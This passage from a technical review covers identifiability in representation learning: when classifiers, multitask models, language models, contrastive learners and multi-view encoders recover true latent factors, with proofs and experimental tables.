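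The same problem affects ResNet-50, one of the two networks that they tested on ImageNet-X, a set of photographs that people labeled for properties such as unusual pose or brightness. ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 numbers, but ImageNet has only 1,000 classes. The other network, ViT-B/16, outputs 768 numbers and could satisfy the condition. Linear classifiers could predict most of the labeled properties better than chance from the networks' representations. However, some properties, such as brightness, were predictable even from untrained networks, and nobody knows the true factors behind these photographs.

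### What several tasks add

Trained classifiers need more labels than encoder outputs to agree up to a linear map, but many small tasks can take the place of many labels. *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (Chen, Horwood and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that share one encoder g across many regression tasks. For each task t, the network models the target as w_t·g(x) plus Gaussian noise of fixed variance, where w_t is the task's own weight vector.

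If two such networks make identical predictions, w_a,t·g_a(x) = w_b,t·g_b(x) for every task. We don't need to take differences because there is no Z(x) to cancel. With d factors, d tasks suffice if their weight vectors are linearly independent and the encoder's outputs span d dimensions. For the photographs, three tasks with targets z1 + z3, z2 − z3 and z3 would be enough. A fourth task with target z1 + z2 adds nothing, because it is the sum of the first two.

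If the true targets are linear in the true factors, the encoder recovers those factors up to a linear map. This assumption plays the same role as the clusters in Reizinger and colleagues' model. If the targets were linear in z1² instead of z1, the encoder would recover z1².

Chen and colleagues then use differences between tasks to remove the matrix. They assume that, in each task, some factors are causes of the target and the others are effects of it, and that this division changes from task to task. If hue is an effect and position is a cause in one task, then in their model the average hue changes with the target but the average position does not. A learned number that mixed hue into position would therefore change with the target when it should not. Other tasks separate other factors in the same way.

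In practice, they freeze the encoder and use maximum likelihood to fit a matrix and each task's division into causes and effects. They prove recovery up to permutation and scale if 2d + 1 combinations of task and target value have means and variances that differ in 2d linearly independent ways.

The weak point is the assumption that the factors are independent given the task and the target. Two causes of the same target normally become dependent once we know the target, because if one is large the other must be small. Chen and colleagues remove this dependence by averaging over all possible task weights, which keeps the likelihood simple, but their theorem assumes that the true distribution also has this simplified form. The simplification did little harm in their simulations, even though the causes there jointly determined the target. With 200 tasks and a linear mixing function, the average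 correlation between each true factor and its learned counterpart was about 99% or higher for 3 to 50 factors.

They also applied the method to 21,263 superconductors. The tasks were 80 properties computed from the chemical formula, such as mean atomic mass. Nobody knows the true factors, so they trained the model five times and compared the runs. The table gives the average correlation between runs, in per cent. The middle column allows a linear map between runs, and the right-hand column allows only reordering and rescaling of the factors after the second stage.

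| Number of learned factors | Correlation up to a linear map | Correlation factor by factor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| 10 | 97.2 | 96.9 |
| 20 | 93.2 | 84.6 |
| 40 | 78.6 | 46.3 |
| 80 | 52.0 | 48.9 |

Chen and colleagues infer that the 80 properties amount to only 10 to 20 independent tasks. This is consistent with the diversity condition, since the tasks cannot determine every direction of a representation with more dimensions than that. Even high agreement between runs does not show that the learned factors are the ones that generated the data.

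### When the diversity condition fails

In the example with the labels cat, dog and fox, suppose that the encoder outputs three numbers but the third entry of every label vector is 0. For the same photograph, one model could output (2, 1, 0) and another (2, 1, s), where s is any function of the photograph, such as its average brightness. The two models give the same probabilities, but in general no matrix converts the first model's representations into the second's.

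Marconato and colleagues determine exactly what remains fixed in such cases for next-token predictors, meaning language models of the exponential form. The log odds of each token against a reference token y₀ form a table with a row for every text and a column for every token. The table depends only on the probabilities, so equivalent models share it. They call its rank, the number of linearly independent columns, the effective complexity of the model. In the example it is 2, although the encoder outputs three numbers.

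Only the part of g(x) in a subspace of that dimension affects the probabilities, and the same holds for the differences between token vectors. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models give the same probabilities if and only if they have the same effective complexity and invertible linear maps connect these effective parts in a way that preserves the dot products. Everything outside the effective subspaces can differ between the models. The two representations need not have the same length, so the result also applies to a small model and a large one. When the lengths are equal and the diversity condition holds, it reduces to the theorem of Roeder and colleagues.

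This has consequences for the linear patterns that researchers often find in language models. In many models the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that the two differences are parallel within the effective subspace exactly when, for some non-zero constant β and every text s,

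log [p(easy | s) / p(easiest | s)] = β · log [p(lucky | s) / p(luckiest | s)].

The equation involves only probabilities, so it holds in all equivalent models or in none. Parallelism is not guaranteed to carry over between equivalent models outside the effective subspace. For example, if the encoder's third output is always 0, two differences can be (1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0) in one model, which are parallel, and (1, 0, 5) and (2, 0, −3) in an equivalent model, which are not.

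A similar result holds for a property called relational linearity. Suppose we append a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?", to a text s. The model has the property for q if the representation of the text with the question is an affine function (a matrix plus a shift) of the representation of the text alone, at least in the directions that matter for the answer. A linear classifier on the representation of the text alone can then reproduce the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would give when given the question. If the directions involved lie inside the effective subspaces, either all equivalent models have this property or none do, because equivalent models differ in these directions only by an invertible linear map, and an affine relation remains affine under such a map.

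Plots of real language models' representations often show parallel differences after principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation in the whole space. Large variation outside the effective subspaces would dominate such plots and hide the pattern, so in practice it must be small. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may happen to hold for the chosen representation length, or that the architecture and training algorithm may favour some equivalent models over others. Their theorem does not establish which explanation is correct.

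It also assumes that both models use the same tokens and match the same distribution exactly, so it does not cover models whose distributions are only nearly equal. A model of the exponential form cannot match the distribution of real text exactly, because it gives every sequence a probability above zero and some sequences never occur.

### Tasks that fix a subspace

A language model can often perform a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version in which a family of tasks depends on only some directions of the input.

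Each input x is a vector of d observed numbers, and the label in task t is w_t·x plus noise. All the task vectors w_t lie in one r-dimensional subspace, which the authors call the concept subspace. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span it, w_t = Uβ_t for some r numbers β_t. The inputs have mean zero and a known, invertible covariance matrix Λ, and the noise is uncorrelated with them. The average of x times y within task t is then

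E[xy | t] = Λ w_t.

Multiplying by Λ⁻¹ gives w_t, and the vectors from r tasks span the subspace if they are linearly independent. In a three-dimensional example, the tasks w = (1, 0, 0) and w = (1, 1, 0) show that only the first two inputs matter, but they do not determine a preferred pair of axes within that plane. Any two orthonormal bases of the plane differ by a rotation or reflection, so the coordinates Uᵀx are determined only up to a rotation or reflection.

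The tasks determine one block of r coordinates up to a rotation and leave the other d − r undetermined. The matrix can only be a rotation because, by convention, U has orthonormal columns. The theorem is much easier than the earlier ones because x is observed directly, so there is no mixing function to invert. It does require knowing which examples belong to which task. If the β_t average to zero, E[xy] pooled over all tasks is also zero and gives no information about the subspace.

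The theorem concerns linear regression, and Tang and colleagues treat its relevance to real language models as a hypothesis to test. Each of their prompts gave Llama-3-8B 12 examples of one of 34 relations, such as countries and their capitals. They also made corrupted prompts that broke the pattern, for instance by shuffling the labels. They extracted the directions in layer 30's activity that varied most strongly with the correct answers, which formed a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions out of 4,096. They then copied parts of the activity from a clean run into a corrupted run.

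Accuracy was 40.0% without copying and 66.0% with clean prompts. Copying only the subspace, which had 73 dimensions in this run, raised accuracy to 60.5%, closing 78.8% of the gap. Copying the other 4,023 dimensions left it at 40.0%. In another test, inserting the subspace activity of a different relation made the model's answer match that relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for random subspaces of the same size and 3.3% for subspaces from unrelated tasks. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern.

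These experiments show that a small part of the activity carries most of the recoverable information about the task, but not that the theorem determines that part. If each relation counts as one task, 34 relations can fix at most 34 dimensions, fewer than the 68 to 73 that Tang and colleagues extracted. Layer 30 is also close to the end of a 32-layer network, so the subspace may partly encode the answer the model is about to give. Tang and colleagues caution that the result does not imply that the full mechanism of in-context learning is low-dimensional or that one subspace explains all responses to prompts.

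## How do paired views isolate the factors they share?

Labels and tasks can fix a representation up to a matrix, but that matrix may still mix position with hue. Pairs of observations can separate the two. If two photographs show the same object with only its hue changed, a learned number that stays the same in every such pair cannot depend on hue. Many self-supervised methods, which learn without labels, train on such pairs. They usually make the pairs by data augmentation, which randomly alters an image, for instance by cropping it or distorting its colours, in ways that should not change what it shows.

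In *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, Karakasis and Saad (2026) trace the idea of isolating shared factors from paired views to Hotelling, who introduced canonical correlation analysis in 1936. They warn that a high correlation between two transformed views does not show that the views share anything real, because flexible transformations can make unrelated views correlate. A theorem about paired views has to rule out such spurious correlations.

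### Content and style

von Kügelgen and colleagues divide the factors z into a content block c with n_c factors and a style block s with n_s factors. The first view is x = f(c, s). To produce the second, a random subset of the style factors takes new values, which may depend on the old ones, and the same mixing function gives x′ = f(c, s′). A colour distortion, for example, changes hue but leaves position alone.

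Content therefore means whatever the pairs leave unchanged. If the pairs differ in colour, position is content and colour is style, and the roles are reversed if they differ in position. von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular care when choosing augmentations in fields such as medical imaging, because that choice determines which information the encoder discards.

The factors need not be independent. Objects on the left may tend to be red, and content may even cause style. Three conditions take the place of independence:

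- The mixing function f is a diffeomorphism.
- The factors have a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere. This excludes a hue that is an exact function of position.
- Every style factor has a positive probability of changing, and its new value has a smooth density that is positive in some region around the old value.

The last condition excludes augmentations that make only a few fixed changes. If the two views in every pair differ by exactly one unit of hue, z3, then a learned number equal to sin(2π·z3) is the same for both views, although it depends on hue. A horizontal flip causes a similar problem because it sends z1 to −z1 and leaves the distance from the centre line, |z1|, unchanged.

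Under these conditions, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that three ways of learning recover the content block up to an invertible function. All three require the learner to know n_c.

In the generative approach, the learner fits the pairs with a model of the same form as the process assumed to generate them. If the model matches the pairs' distribution exactly, inverting its mixing function gives an encoder whose first n_c outputs recover content. Such models are hard to scale to complex images.

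If the encoder g is invertible, the learner needs no model of the images. It minimises the average squared difference between the first n_c outputs of g(x) and g(x′). Invertibility prevents the trivial solution in which these outputs are constant, but it limits the choice of architecture. The remaining outputs can mix style with content.

The third theorem drops invertibility, which most self-supervised encoders lack. The encoder has only n_c outputs, each between 0 and 1, and minimises

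E‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x)).

The first term measures how much the encoder's outputs for the two views differ. H is the differential entropy of the encoder's output, which is larger when the outputs spread more evenly over the cube (0, 1)^n_c. A constant encoder would make the first term zero, but its entropy would be negative infinity, the worst possible value.

### Proof of the third theorem

1. *A perfect solution exists.* The first term is at least 0. The entropy of a distribution on a cube of volume 1 is at most 0, a value that only the uniform distribution reaches, so the loss cannot fall below 0. One encoder reaches 0. It inverts f, keeps only c, and turns c into independent uniform ranks by Darmois's construction. These outputs agree across views because c does. The construction that defeats recovery from single observations here supplies the target.

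2. *Every minimiser is invariant and uniform.* Since a loss of 0 is attainable, any minimiser must reach it, and this requires both terms to be 0. The two views then give equal outputs with probability 1, and the outputs are uniform on the cube.

3. *The outputs cannot depend on style.* Let h = g∘f, and suppose that one output has a non-zero derivative with respect to hue at some position c* and hue s*. The derivative is continuous, so the output rises or falls steadily over a small interval of hues around s*. Two photographs with position c*, one with a hue slightly above s* and one slightly below, give different outputs. By continuity, so do all pairs with nearby positions and hues. The second and third conditions give this set of pairs a positive probability, which contradicts Step 2. If other style factors change at the same time as hue, they may change by so little that the outputs still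 differ.

4. *The outputs lose nothing about content.* Now h is a function of c alone, and it turns a positive density into a uniform one. This rules out smooth folds. Suppose a single content factor is uniform between 0 and 1 and h(c) = 4c(1 − c), which sends c and 1 − c to the same output. The slope is zero at c = 1/2, so outputs pile up near 1, where their density 1/(2√(1 − y)) grows without bound. A smooth function of one factor without such turning points is steadily rising or falling, and hence invertible.

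The last step depends on smoothness. The function |2c − 1| also maps c and 1 − c to the same value, yet its output is exactly uniform. The theorem excludes it only because it has a corner, and networks built from piecewise linear units can compute it exactly.

With several content factors, the absence of folds makes h invertible near each point but not necessarily overall. To show that h is invertible overall, von Kügelgen and colleagues use a proposition from *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021), whose proof requires h to be "proper". Roughly, this means that if outputs stay away from the edge of the cube, the inputs that produce them must stay away from the edge of the content space. This always holds on a closed surface such as a sphere, but it can fail on an open region. There, a map without folds can cover the cube with the content space in overlapping sheets,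 and if the density of content fades towards the edges of the sheets, the overlaps can still add up to a uniform output. Properness is therefore an extra assumption when there are two or more content factors.

### The link to contrastive learning

InfoNCE is the loss behind SimCLR, a widely used contrastive learner for augmented images. The candidates for each view's partner are the second views of K images. With squared distance as the measure of similarity, the loss for image i is

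‖g(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ′)‖²/τ + log Σⱼ exp(−‖g(xᵢ) − g(xⱼ′)‖²/τ),

where the sum runs over all K candidates and τ is a constant called the temperature. The first term is the disagreement between views. The second is large when many other images have outputs close to g(xᵢ), so up to a constant it estimates the logarithm of the density of outputs at that point. The average of the log density is minus the entropy. Minimising InfoNCE thus pulls partners together and spreads everything else out, as in the third theorem.

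The match is only approximate because the sum counts neighbours within a distance set by τ, so it measures a smoothed version of the entropy even with unlimited candidates. SimCLR also compares outputs by the angle between them, not by squared distance. Barlow Twins rewards agreement between views and penalises correlation between outputs. The perfect solution from Step 1 also minimises its loss, but so may solutions that don't recover content.

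### A test with known factors

von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated five content and five style factors with Gaussian distributions, mixed them with a three-layer neural network, and trained an encoder with InfoNCE. They then used a flexible regression to predict the true factors from the five learned numbers. The table gives R², the share of variance that the predictions explain, averaged over three runs.

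| Probability that each style factor changes | Dependence among the factors | Content R² | Style R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | None | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | None | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | Within each block | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | Within each block, and content causes style | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The encoder recovers content in every setting, but style also becomes predictable in the last two. In the last row, much of this predictability is harmless, because style there is a linear function of content plus noise. If the five content factors and the noise all have variance 1, and the coefficients come from a standard normal distribution, content alone explains roughly 80% of the variance in style. An encoder that isolated content perfectly would therefore score about that much.

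This cannot explain the third row, where style does not depend on content. The encoder actually stored some style there, which von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute to correlations among the content factors that let three learned numbers capture nearly all of the content and left two free to store style. Correlated factors still satisfy the theorem's conditions unless one is an exact function of the others, so the encoder stored style because training was imperfect.

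### Choosing the wrong content dimension

If the encoder has fewer outputs than there are content factors, it cannot represent all the content and learns a lower-dimensional mixture of it. In the simulation without dependence, an encoder with one output reached a content R² of about 0.2, the same as recovering one of five independent factors would give.

An encoder with too many outputs also encodes style. Suppose the content is the two position coordinates and the encoder has three outputs. If all three depend only on position, they lie on a surface inside the cube. A surface has no volume, so the entropy is minus infinity. Letting one output vary with hue, a style factor, reduces agreement between the views somewhat but makes the entropy finite, so the exact minimiser must include style. With the right number of outputs, one encoder achieves the best value of both the agreement and entropy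 terms.

InfoNCE's smoothed estimate of entropy stays finite, which makes a practical remedy possible. In *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations*, Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) multiplied the agreement term by a weight and increased that weight until the two views nearly agreed. In the simulation with five content factors, the extra outputs of larger encoders captured style at the standard weight, but with the increased weight these encoders stored only content.

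They repeated the test on coloured images of simple shapes. At the standard weight on agreement, style R² was 0.75 with weak augmentations and 0.38 with strong ones. Raising the weight reduced style R² to between 0.04 and 0.08 at every augmentation strength, while content R² stayed at 1.0. Lowering the temperature also gives more weight to agreement. *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (2025) proves that the outputs of contrastive learning with an adjustable temperature take on the intrinsic dimension of the shared factors.

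### Rendered images

Real augmentations act on pixels, and only indirectly on factors. To see which factors they preserve, von Kügelgen and colleagues built Causal3DIdent, a dataset of rendered scenes in which a spotlight shines on one of seven objects, such as a teapot or a hare. Eleven factors describe each scene: the object's class, its position and rotation along three axes each, the hues of the object, background and spotlight, and the spotlight's position. Some factors depend on others. For instance, a hare's hue tends to fall between those of the background and the spotlight.

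They trained encoders with eight outputs on two kinds of image pairs. For one kind, they applied ordinary augmentations to the images, and for the other, they changed the true factors and rendered the scene again. The table shows how well the encoders' outputs predicted some of the factors. The class scores come from a linear classifier, and guessing among the seven classes would score about 0.14.

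| What differs between the views | Class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| True hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| True positions | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.29 |

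Neither augmentation changes the object's class, so class should be content in every row. Yet the encoder stored it reliably only when both augmentations were used together. With crops alone, hue was enough to match the two views, and the encoder learned hue instead. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point to a mismatch with the theory. Colour distortion alters colours in about three independent ways, but each hue in the dataset is a single number, so distorted images fall outside what the renderer can produce. Any new regularity the distorted images share can then count as content. One augmentation may also change several factors in a correlated way, and class is discrete although the theorems assume continuous factors.

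The successful combination matches what practitioners have found on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that it isolates class as the only content, but this is too strong, because the same encoder also predicted rotation with a score of 0.74 and position with 0.59.

Changing the true hues comes closer to the assumptions, but the encoder still falls short. Eight factors stay fixed, which equals the number of outputs, so the encoder should recover all eight. Its score for rotation was only 0.30, close to the 0.28 it scored when the rotations themselves changed between views and it should have discarded them. Since each class has its own typical rotations, the encoder had probably learned little about rotation beyond what can be inferred from class. von Kügelgen and colleagues suspect that training used too few candidate images, so the encoder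 could tell them apart without some of the content factors.

### Views from different modalities

A photograph and its caption do not come from the same mixing function, and each contains information that the other lacks. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, extend the theorem to this case. Their two observations are

x₁ = f₁(c, s, m₁) and x₂ = f₂(c, s′, m₂),

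where m₁ and m₂ are factors specific to each modality, such as background noise. They assume that m₁ and m₂ are independent of each other and of everything else, and that f₁ and f₂ are both diffeomorphisms. Content and style may still depend on each other. Each modality has its own encoder, and the loss averages the entropies of the two sets of outputs. Both encoders then recover the content block, provided that its size is known.

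Because the two encoders must agree, their outputs cannot depend on the other factors. The second encoder's output cannot vary with m₂, because m₂ has no influence on x₁. The output also cannot change with the style s′, because when x₁ is fixed and s′ ranges over the values near s, the second output must always equal the first. The final step, invertibility on content, uses the same argument as before.

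In simulations with different mixing functions and modality-specific factors, content R² was between 0.95 and 1.00 and modality-specific R² was 0.00 throughout. Style R² again rose with dependence, from 0.00 to 0.89.

Daunhawer and colleagues also paired rendered scenes with written descriptions. Both the image and the text gave the object's shape and its rough position, such as top left. The text named the colour using a randomly chosen palette, so colour was only loosely shared and counted as style. Rotation, lighting and background affected only the image, and the choice among five types of phrase affected only the text.

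Encoders with at least three or four outputs captured shape and position well, and larger ones also stored colour. They mostly discarded the image-specific factors, but a classifier could still recover the phrase type with 48 to 80% accuracy. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrase type being discrete, so the same problem may arise with other text, where many factors are discrete. Their theorem also requires content to match exactly in every pair, so a caption that misnames the object violates it.

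### Recovering style as well

Discarding style hurts later tasks that need it. Colour, for example, is a nuisance when recognising objects but helps distinguish flower species. Eastwood and colleagues recover the style factors too by recording which augmentation settings the two views share.

Suppose the augmentations are a colour distortion and a rotation. One set of pairs uses different settings for both. A second set uses the same colour distortion on both views but different rotations, and a third uses the same rotation but different colour distortions. The network has a separate group of outputs for each set, and each group must match between the two views of every pair in its set. The theorem on content implies that the first group depends on content alone, the second on content and colour, and the third on content and rotation.

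To remove content from the last two groups, the loss maximises the joint entropy of all the outputs. When the loss is minimised, the outputs are uniform on a cube and therefore independent of one another, so the colour output is independent of content. Eastwood and colleagues also assume that the true colour factor after augmentation is a single number and is independent of content. For each fixed value of content, the encoder therefore maps the same distribution of true colour to a uniform one. Because colour is a single number, the output must be either the rank of the true colour or 1 minus that rank. By continuity, the choice is the same for every value of content, so the output depends on colour alone.

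The argument fails for a style block with two factors. In the earlier example, rotating position by an angle equal to hue gives two outputs that are jointly statistically independent of hue, even though they change with hue when position is held fixed.

The independence assumption is the larger restriction. It holds if style and content are independent in the original data, or if the augmentation completely replaces the old style value. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) notes that style often depends on content, as illumination does on the geometry of an object. Eastwood and colleagues call the case where style depends on content and the augmentation only partially changes it "arguably the most realistic setting", and consider recovering the style factors infeasible there. They conjecture that their method would instead recover the part of style that content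 does not determine.

Their ImageNet results were mixed. They trained one group of outputs for spatial style and one for appearance, then evaluated the network on 13 other tasks. The final outputs, to which the loss applies, did better on these tasks than those of standard SimCLR. But in practice people use an earlier layer, which scored about 20 percentage points higher than the final outputs. Fine-tuning with the new loss barely improved that layer, and training from scratch with it made performance worse.

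Koyama, Miyato and Fukumizu (2022), in *Invariance-adapted decomposition and Lasso-type contrastive learning*, divide the factors more finely, without assuming independence, by grouping them according to which augmentations leave them unchanged. With colour distortion and rotation, one block is changed by neither, one by rotation only, one by colour distortion only, and one by both. If some invertible representation separates the factors in this way, and the augmentations can move them freely enough, any other such representation has the same blocks up to invertible functions. Their proof that a particular objective finds such a representation covers only linear augmentations, and that objective is too hard to optimise directly.

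### Recovering both blocks up to a rotation

*SplitJEPA* adds a further kind of pair, and in return recovers both blocks almost exactly. It belongs to the joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict one observation's representation from another's and never reconstruct the observation itself. Hua, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SplitJEPA*, build on a theorem by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*

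Klindt and colleagues assume that the factors are independent standard Gaussians and that every factor changes a little between two views:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. The encoder makes the representations of the two views as similar as possible while keeping its outputs uncorrelated, with variance 1.

Any function of Gaussian factors is a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, and the part of degree k has correlation ρᵏ between the views. If ρ = 0.5, z1 has correlation 0.5, (z1² − 1)/√2 has 0.25, and an equal mixture of the two has 0.375. The outputs most correlated between the views are therefore linear, and since they are uncorrelated with variance 1, h(z) = Qz for a rotation or reflection Q. Klindt and colleagues also prove the converse, that among independent factors whose distribution is the same in both views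 and whose changes consist of a predictable part plus independent noise, only Gaussian ones give this linear guarantee. They checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

The rotation can still mix position with hue. Hua and colleagues remove this mixing with pairs that share content. In the simplest case, with one content factor z1 and one style factor z3, the first output is

ẑ1 = cos θ · z1 − sin θ · z3.

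If two views differ only in hue, ẑ1 changes by −sin θ times the change in hue. Requiring ẑ1 to agree across the views forces sin θ = 0, so ẑ1 is z1 or −z1. The second output, sin θ · z1 + cos θ · z3, then no longer depends on position. Because the rows of Q are perpendicular, the same argument works for larger blocks, and it leaves a separate rotation or reflection undetermined within each block.

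This needs much less variation in style than von Kügelgen and colleagues require, because the style changes only have to cover every direction in the style block. If hue is the only style factor, pairs that always differ by exactly one unit of hue would suffice, since the first stage has already excluded functions such as the sine. But if camera angle and lighting always changed in a fixed proportion, some combination of the two would never change, and the learner could not distinguish it from content.

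The result is also fragile when style varies little between views. Let ε be the average squared disagreement between the two views' content outputs, and μ the smallest average squared change in any style direction. The size of the leakage from style into content is then at most √(ε/μ). With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 if μ = 1 but 1 if μ = 0.01.

This result requires a Gaussian model in which content and style are independent, whereas von Kügelgen and colleagues allow them to depend on each other. The learner must also be given the sizes of both blocks.

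Hua and colleagues tested the method on four content and four style factors that satisfy these assumptions. They trained the encoder on the predictive pairs, froze it, and used 30,000 content-sharing pairs to find the four directions that changed least between partners. R² was 0.998 for content and 0.997 for style, and leakage from style into content was 0.003. Shuffling the pairs, so that partners no longer shared content, reduced R² to 0.71 for both blocks. LeJEPA, which omits the second stage, scored 0.96. A random rotation would give about 0.5, so the encoder had nearly separated the blocks before the second stage, although LeJEPA's theorem does not guarantee this.

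They also trained simulated robot arms to imitate successful demonstrations of pushing or picking up a cube. They formed content-sharing pairs by matching moments across demonstrations and by pairing two cameras' views of the same moment. When the camera moved at test time, a policy that used only the content block pushed the cube to within 10 cm of its goal in 71.5% of trials, compared with 25.0% for a policy based on LeJEPA and 48.0% for one based on R3M, an existing visual representation for robots. On the harder task of picking up the cube with a moved camera, the content-block policy succeeded in only 30.3% of trials, compared with 10.0% for LeJEPA.

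These trials show that the training helps control, but not that discarding style is the reason, because policies that received both blocks did about as well, with 75.3% on the pushing task. The trials also cannot confirm the theorem, since the matched moments share content only approximately and the robot's true factors were not constructed to be Gaussian.

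## What can be recovered by combining several blocks?

From two views, a learner can recover one block, the factors they share. With more views, each depending on only some of the factors, different sets of views share different factors, and the resulting blocks overlap. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, prove that a learner can recover all these blocks at once and give rules for dividing and merging them. Their motivating example is a patient who has several medical tests. An X-ray shows a broken bone, an MRI scan shows how the fracture affected nearby tissue, and a blood sample may reveal an infection.

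### Views that depend on different factors

Each view x_k depends on a set S_k of the factors through its own mixing function f_k. A colour photograph of the moving object depends on horizontal position z1, vertical position z2 and hue z3. A greyscale image that renders every hue as the same grey depends only on z1 and z2, and a scan that records colour along the horizontal axis depends only on z1 and z3. The greyscale image and the scan share only z1, so combining them recovers horizontal position up to an invertible function, although neither isolates it alone.

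The theorem keeps the two-view conditions on the mixing functions and on the density of the factors. The factors may again depend on one another. The learner must observe the views together, with each X-ray matched to its blood sample.

For a single set of views, the learner trains one encoder per view. Each encoder has one output per shared factor, and each output lies between 0 and 1. The loss sums the disagreement between every pair of encoders and subtracts the entropy of each encoder's outputs. The proof follows the two-view proof for content and style except at one step. In the two-view proof, an output cannot depend on a style factor because augmentation changes that factor between the views. Here, if a factor is not shared by all the views, at least one view does not depend on it. An encoder whose output varied with the factor would disagree with that view's encoder, which has no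 access to it. The theorem therefore needs no assumption about how style changes.

### One encoder per view

Four views form 11 different sets of two or more, and separate training for each set would take 28 encoders. A second theorem of Yao and colleagues needs only four. The encoder r_k has one output for each factor behind view k. For every set V of views that includes view k, a "content selector" φ, which is a list of zeros and ones, picks the outputs that represent the factors shared within V. The loss is

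Σ_V Σ_{k<k′ in V} E‖φ_{V,k}[r_k(x_k)] − φ_{V,k′}[r_k′(x_k′)]‖ − Σ_k H(t_k(r_k(x_k))).

The first part measures how much the selected outputs differ between views, over all sets V. The second part rewards encoders that lose no information. It measures the entropy H after applying a further learned function t_k to the outputs of r_k. Without t_k, the entropy term would push the outputs of r_k towards a uniform distribution on a cube, where all coordinates are independent. If hue depends on position, such outputs could not represent hue and position in separate coordinates. The function t_k can turn dependent outputs into independent ranks by Darmois's construction, so r_k can preserve the dependence between the factors.

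The first part of the loss is zero when the selectors pick nothing, so minimizing the loss does not determine the size of the blocks. Among the solutions with the lowest loss, the theorem takes one that selects as many outputs as possible. The selected outputs must agree across the views in V, so they can depend only on the factors those views share. If the views share four factors, an invertible encoder can have at most four outputs that depend only on those factors. Encoders that invert the true mixing functions reach the maximum for every V at once.

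The learner no longer needs to know the size of any shared block, but it still needs to know how many factors lie behind each view. The search over selectors is also hard in practice. Yao and colleagues call it highly non-convex and recommend replacing the selectors' zeros and ones with a differentiable approximation or treating the block sizes as settings to tune.

### Intersection, complement and union

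Once a learner has recovered two blocks, it can also recover the factors that belong to both. The proof treats the two learned blocks as new views and applies the first theorem to them. This intersection rule requires no independence.

The complement rule applies to the factors that are in the first block but not the second, and requires them to be independent of the intersection. Yao and colleagues base it on a theorem from *Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision* (2021), which models each view as a mixture of shared and private components and assumes that the two are independent. That paper defends the assumption by noting that the private part of an augmented image is random noise, and that style can change drastically between, say, audio and video without changing the identity of the subject. The second argument is weaker because independence requires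 style to have the same distribution for every subject, and style can vary drastically without meeting that condition.

Independence is enough if only one factor is left over. The learner looks for an output that completes the representation and is independent of the intersection. The rank argument for recovering a single style factor shows that this output depends only on the leftover factor. With two or more leftover factors, the rule can fail, as in the earlier example of a position rotated by an angle equal to the hue.

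The union rule covers all the factors in either block. Yao and colleagues require the intersection and the two leftover parts to be mutually independent, because their proof recovers the three parts separately and then joins them. But the union can be recovered even if all the factors depend on one another. Let u and w be the learned versions of the two blocks, and v the learned version of their intersection. The learner can rewrite w as (v, s), where s contains one number for each factor that is only in the second block. Then u determines the first block and hence v, and v and s determine the second block, so the pair (u, s) recovers the union.

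### Four views of six factors

Yao and colleagues illustrate the theory with six factors and four views, labelled A to D here:

- A depends on factors 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.
- B depends on factors 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6.
- C depends on factors 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6.
- D depends on factors 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6.

Every view contains factors 1 and 2, and each of the other four factors is missing from exactly one view. The table lists the block that each set of views recovers.

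| Views | Recovered block |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| A and C | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| A and D | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| B and C | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| B and D | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| C and D | 1, 2, 4, 6 |
| A, B and C | 1, 2, 3 |
| A, B and D | 1, 2, 5 |
| A, C and D | 1, 2, 4 |
| B, C and D | 1, 2, 6 |
| All four | 1, 2 |

The single encoder for view A has five outputs. The selector for all four views picks two of them, which depend only on factors 1 and 2. The selector for A, B and C picks the same two and a third, which may depend on factors 1, 2 and 3. Of the remaining two outputs, one may depend on factors 1, 2 and 4, and the other on factors 1, 2 and 5. No output mixes factor 3 with factor 4 or 5, even if these factors are strongly correlated.

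The data do not determine any finer division. Suppose we replace factor 3 by z3 + z1. Views A, B and C contain both factors, so their mixing functions can subtract z1. View D does not contain factor 3, so all four views stay the same. We could not replace factor 3 by z3 + z4 in this way, because view B contains factor 3 but not factor 4 and so cannot subtract z4. In general, a factor can be mixed with another without changing the data if every view that contains the first also contains the second.

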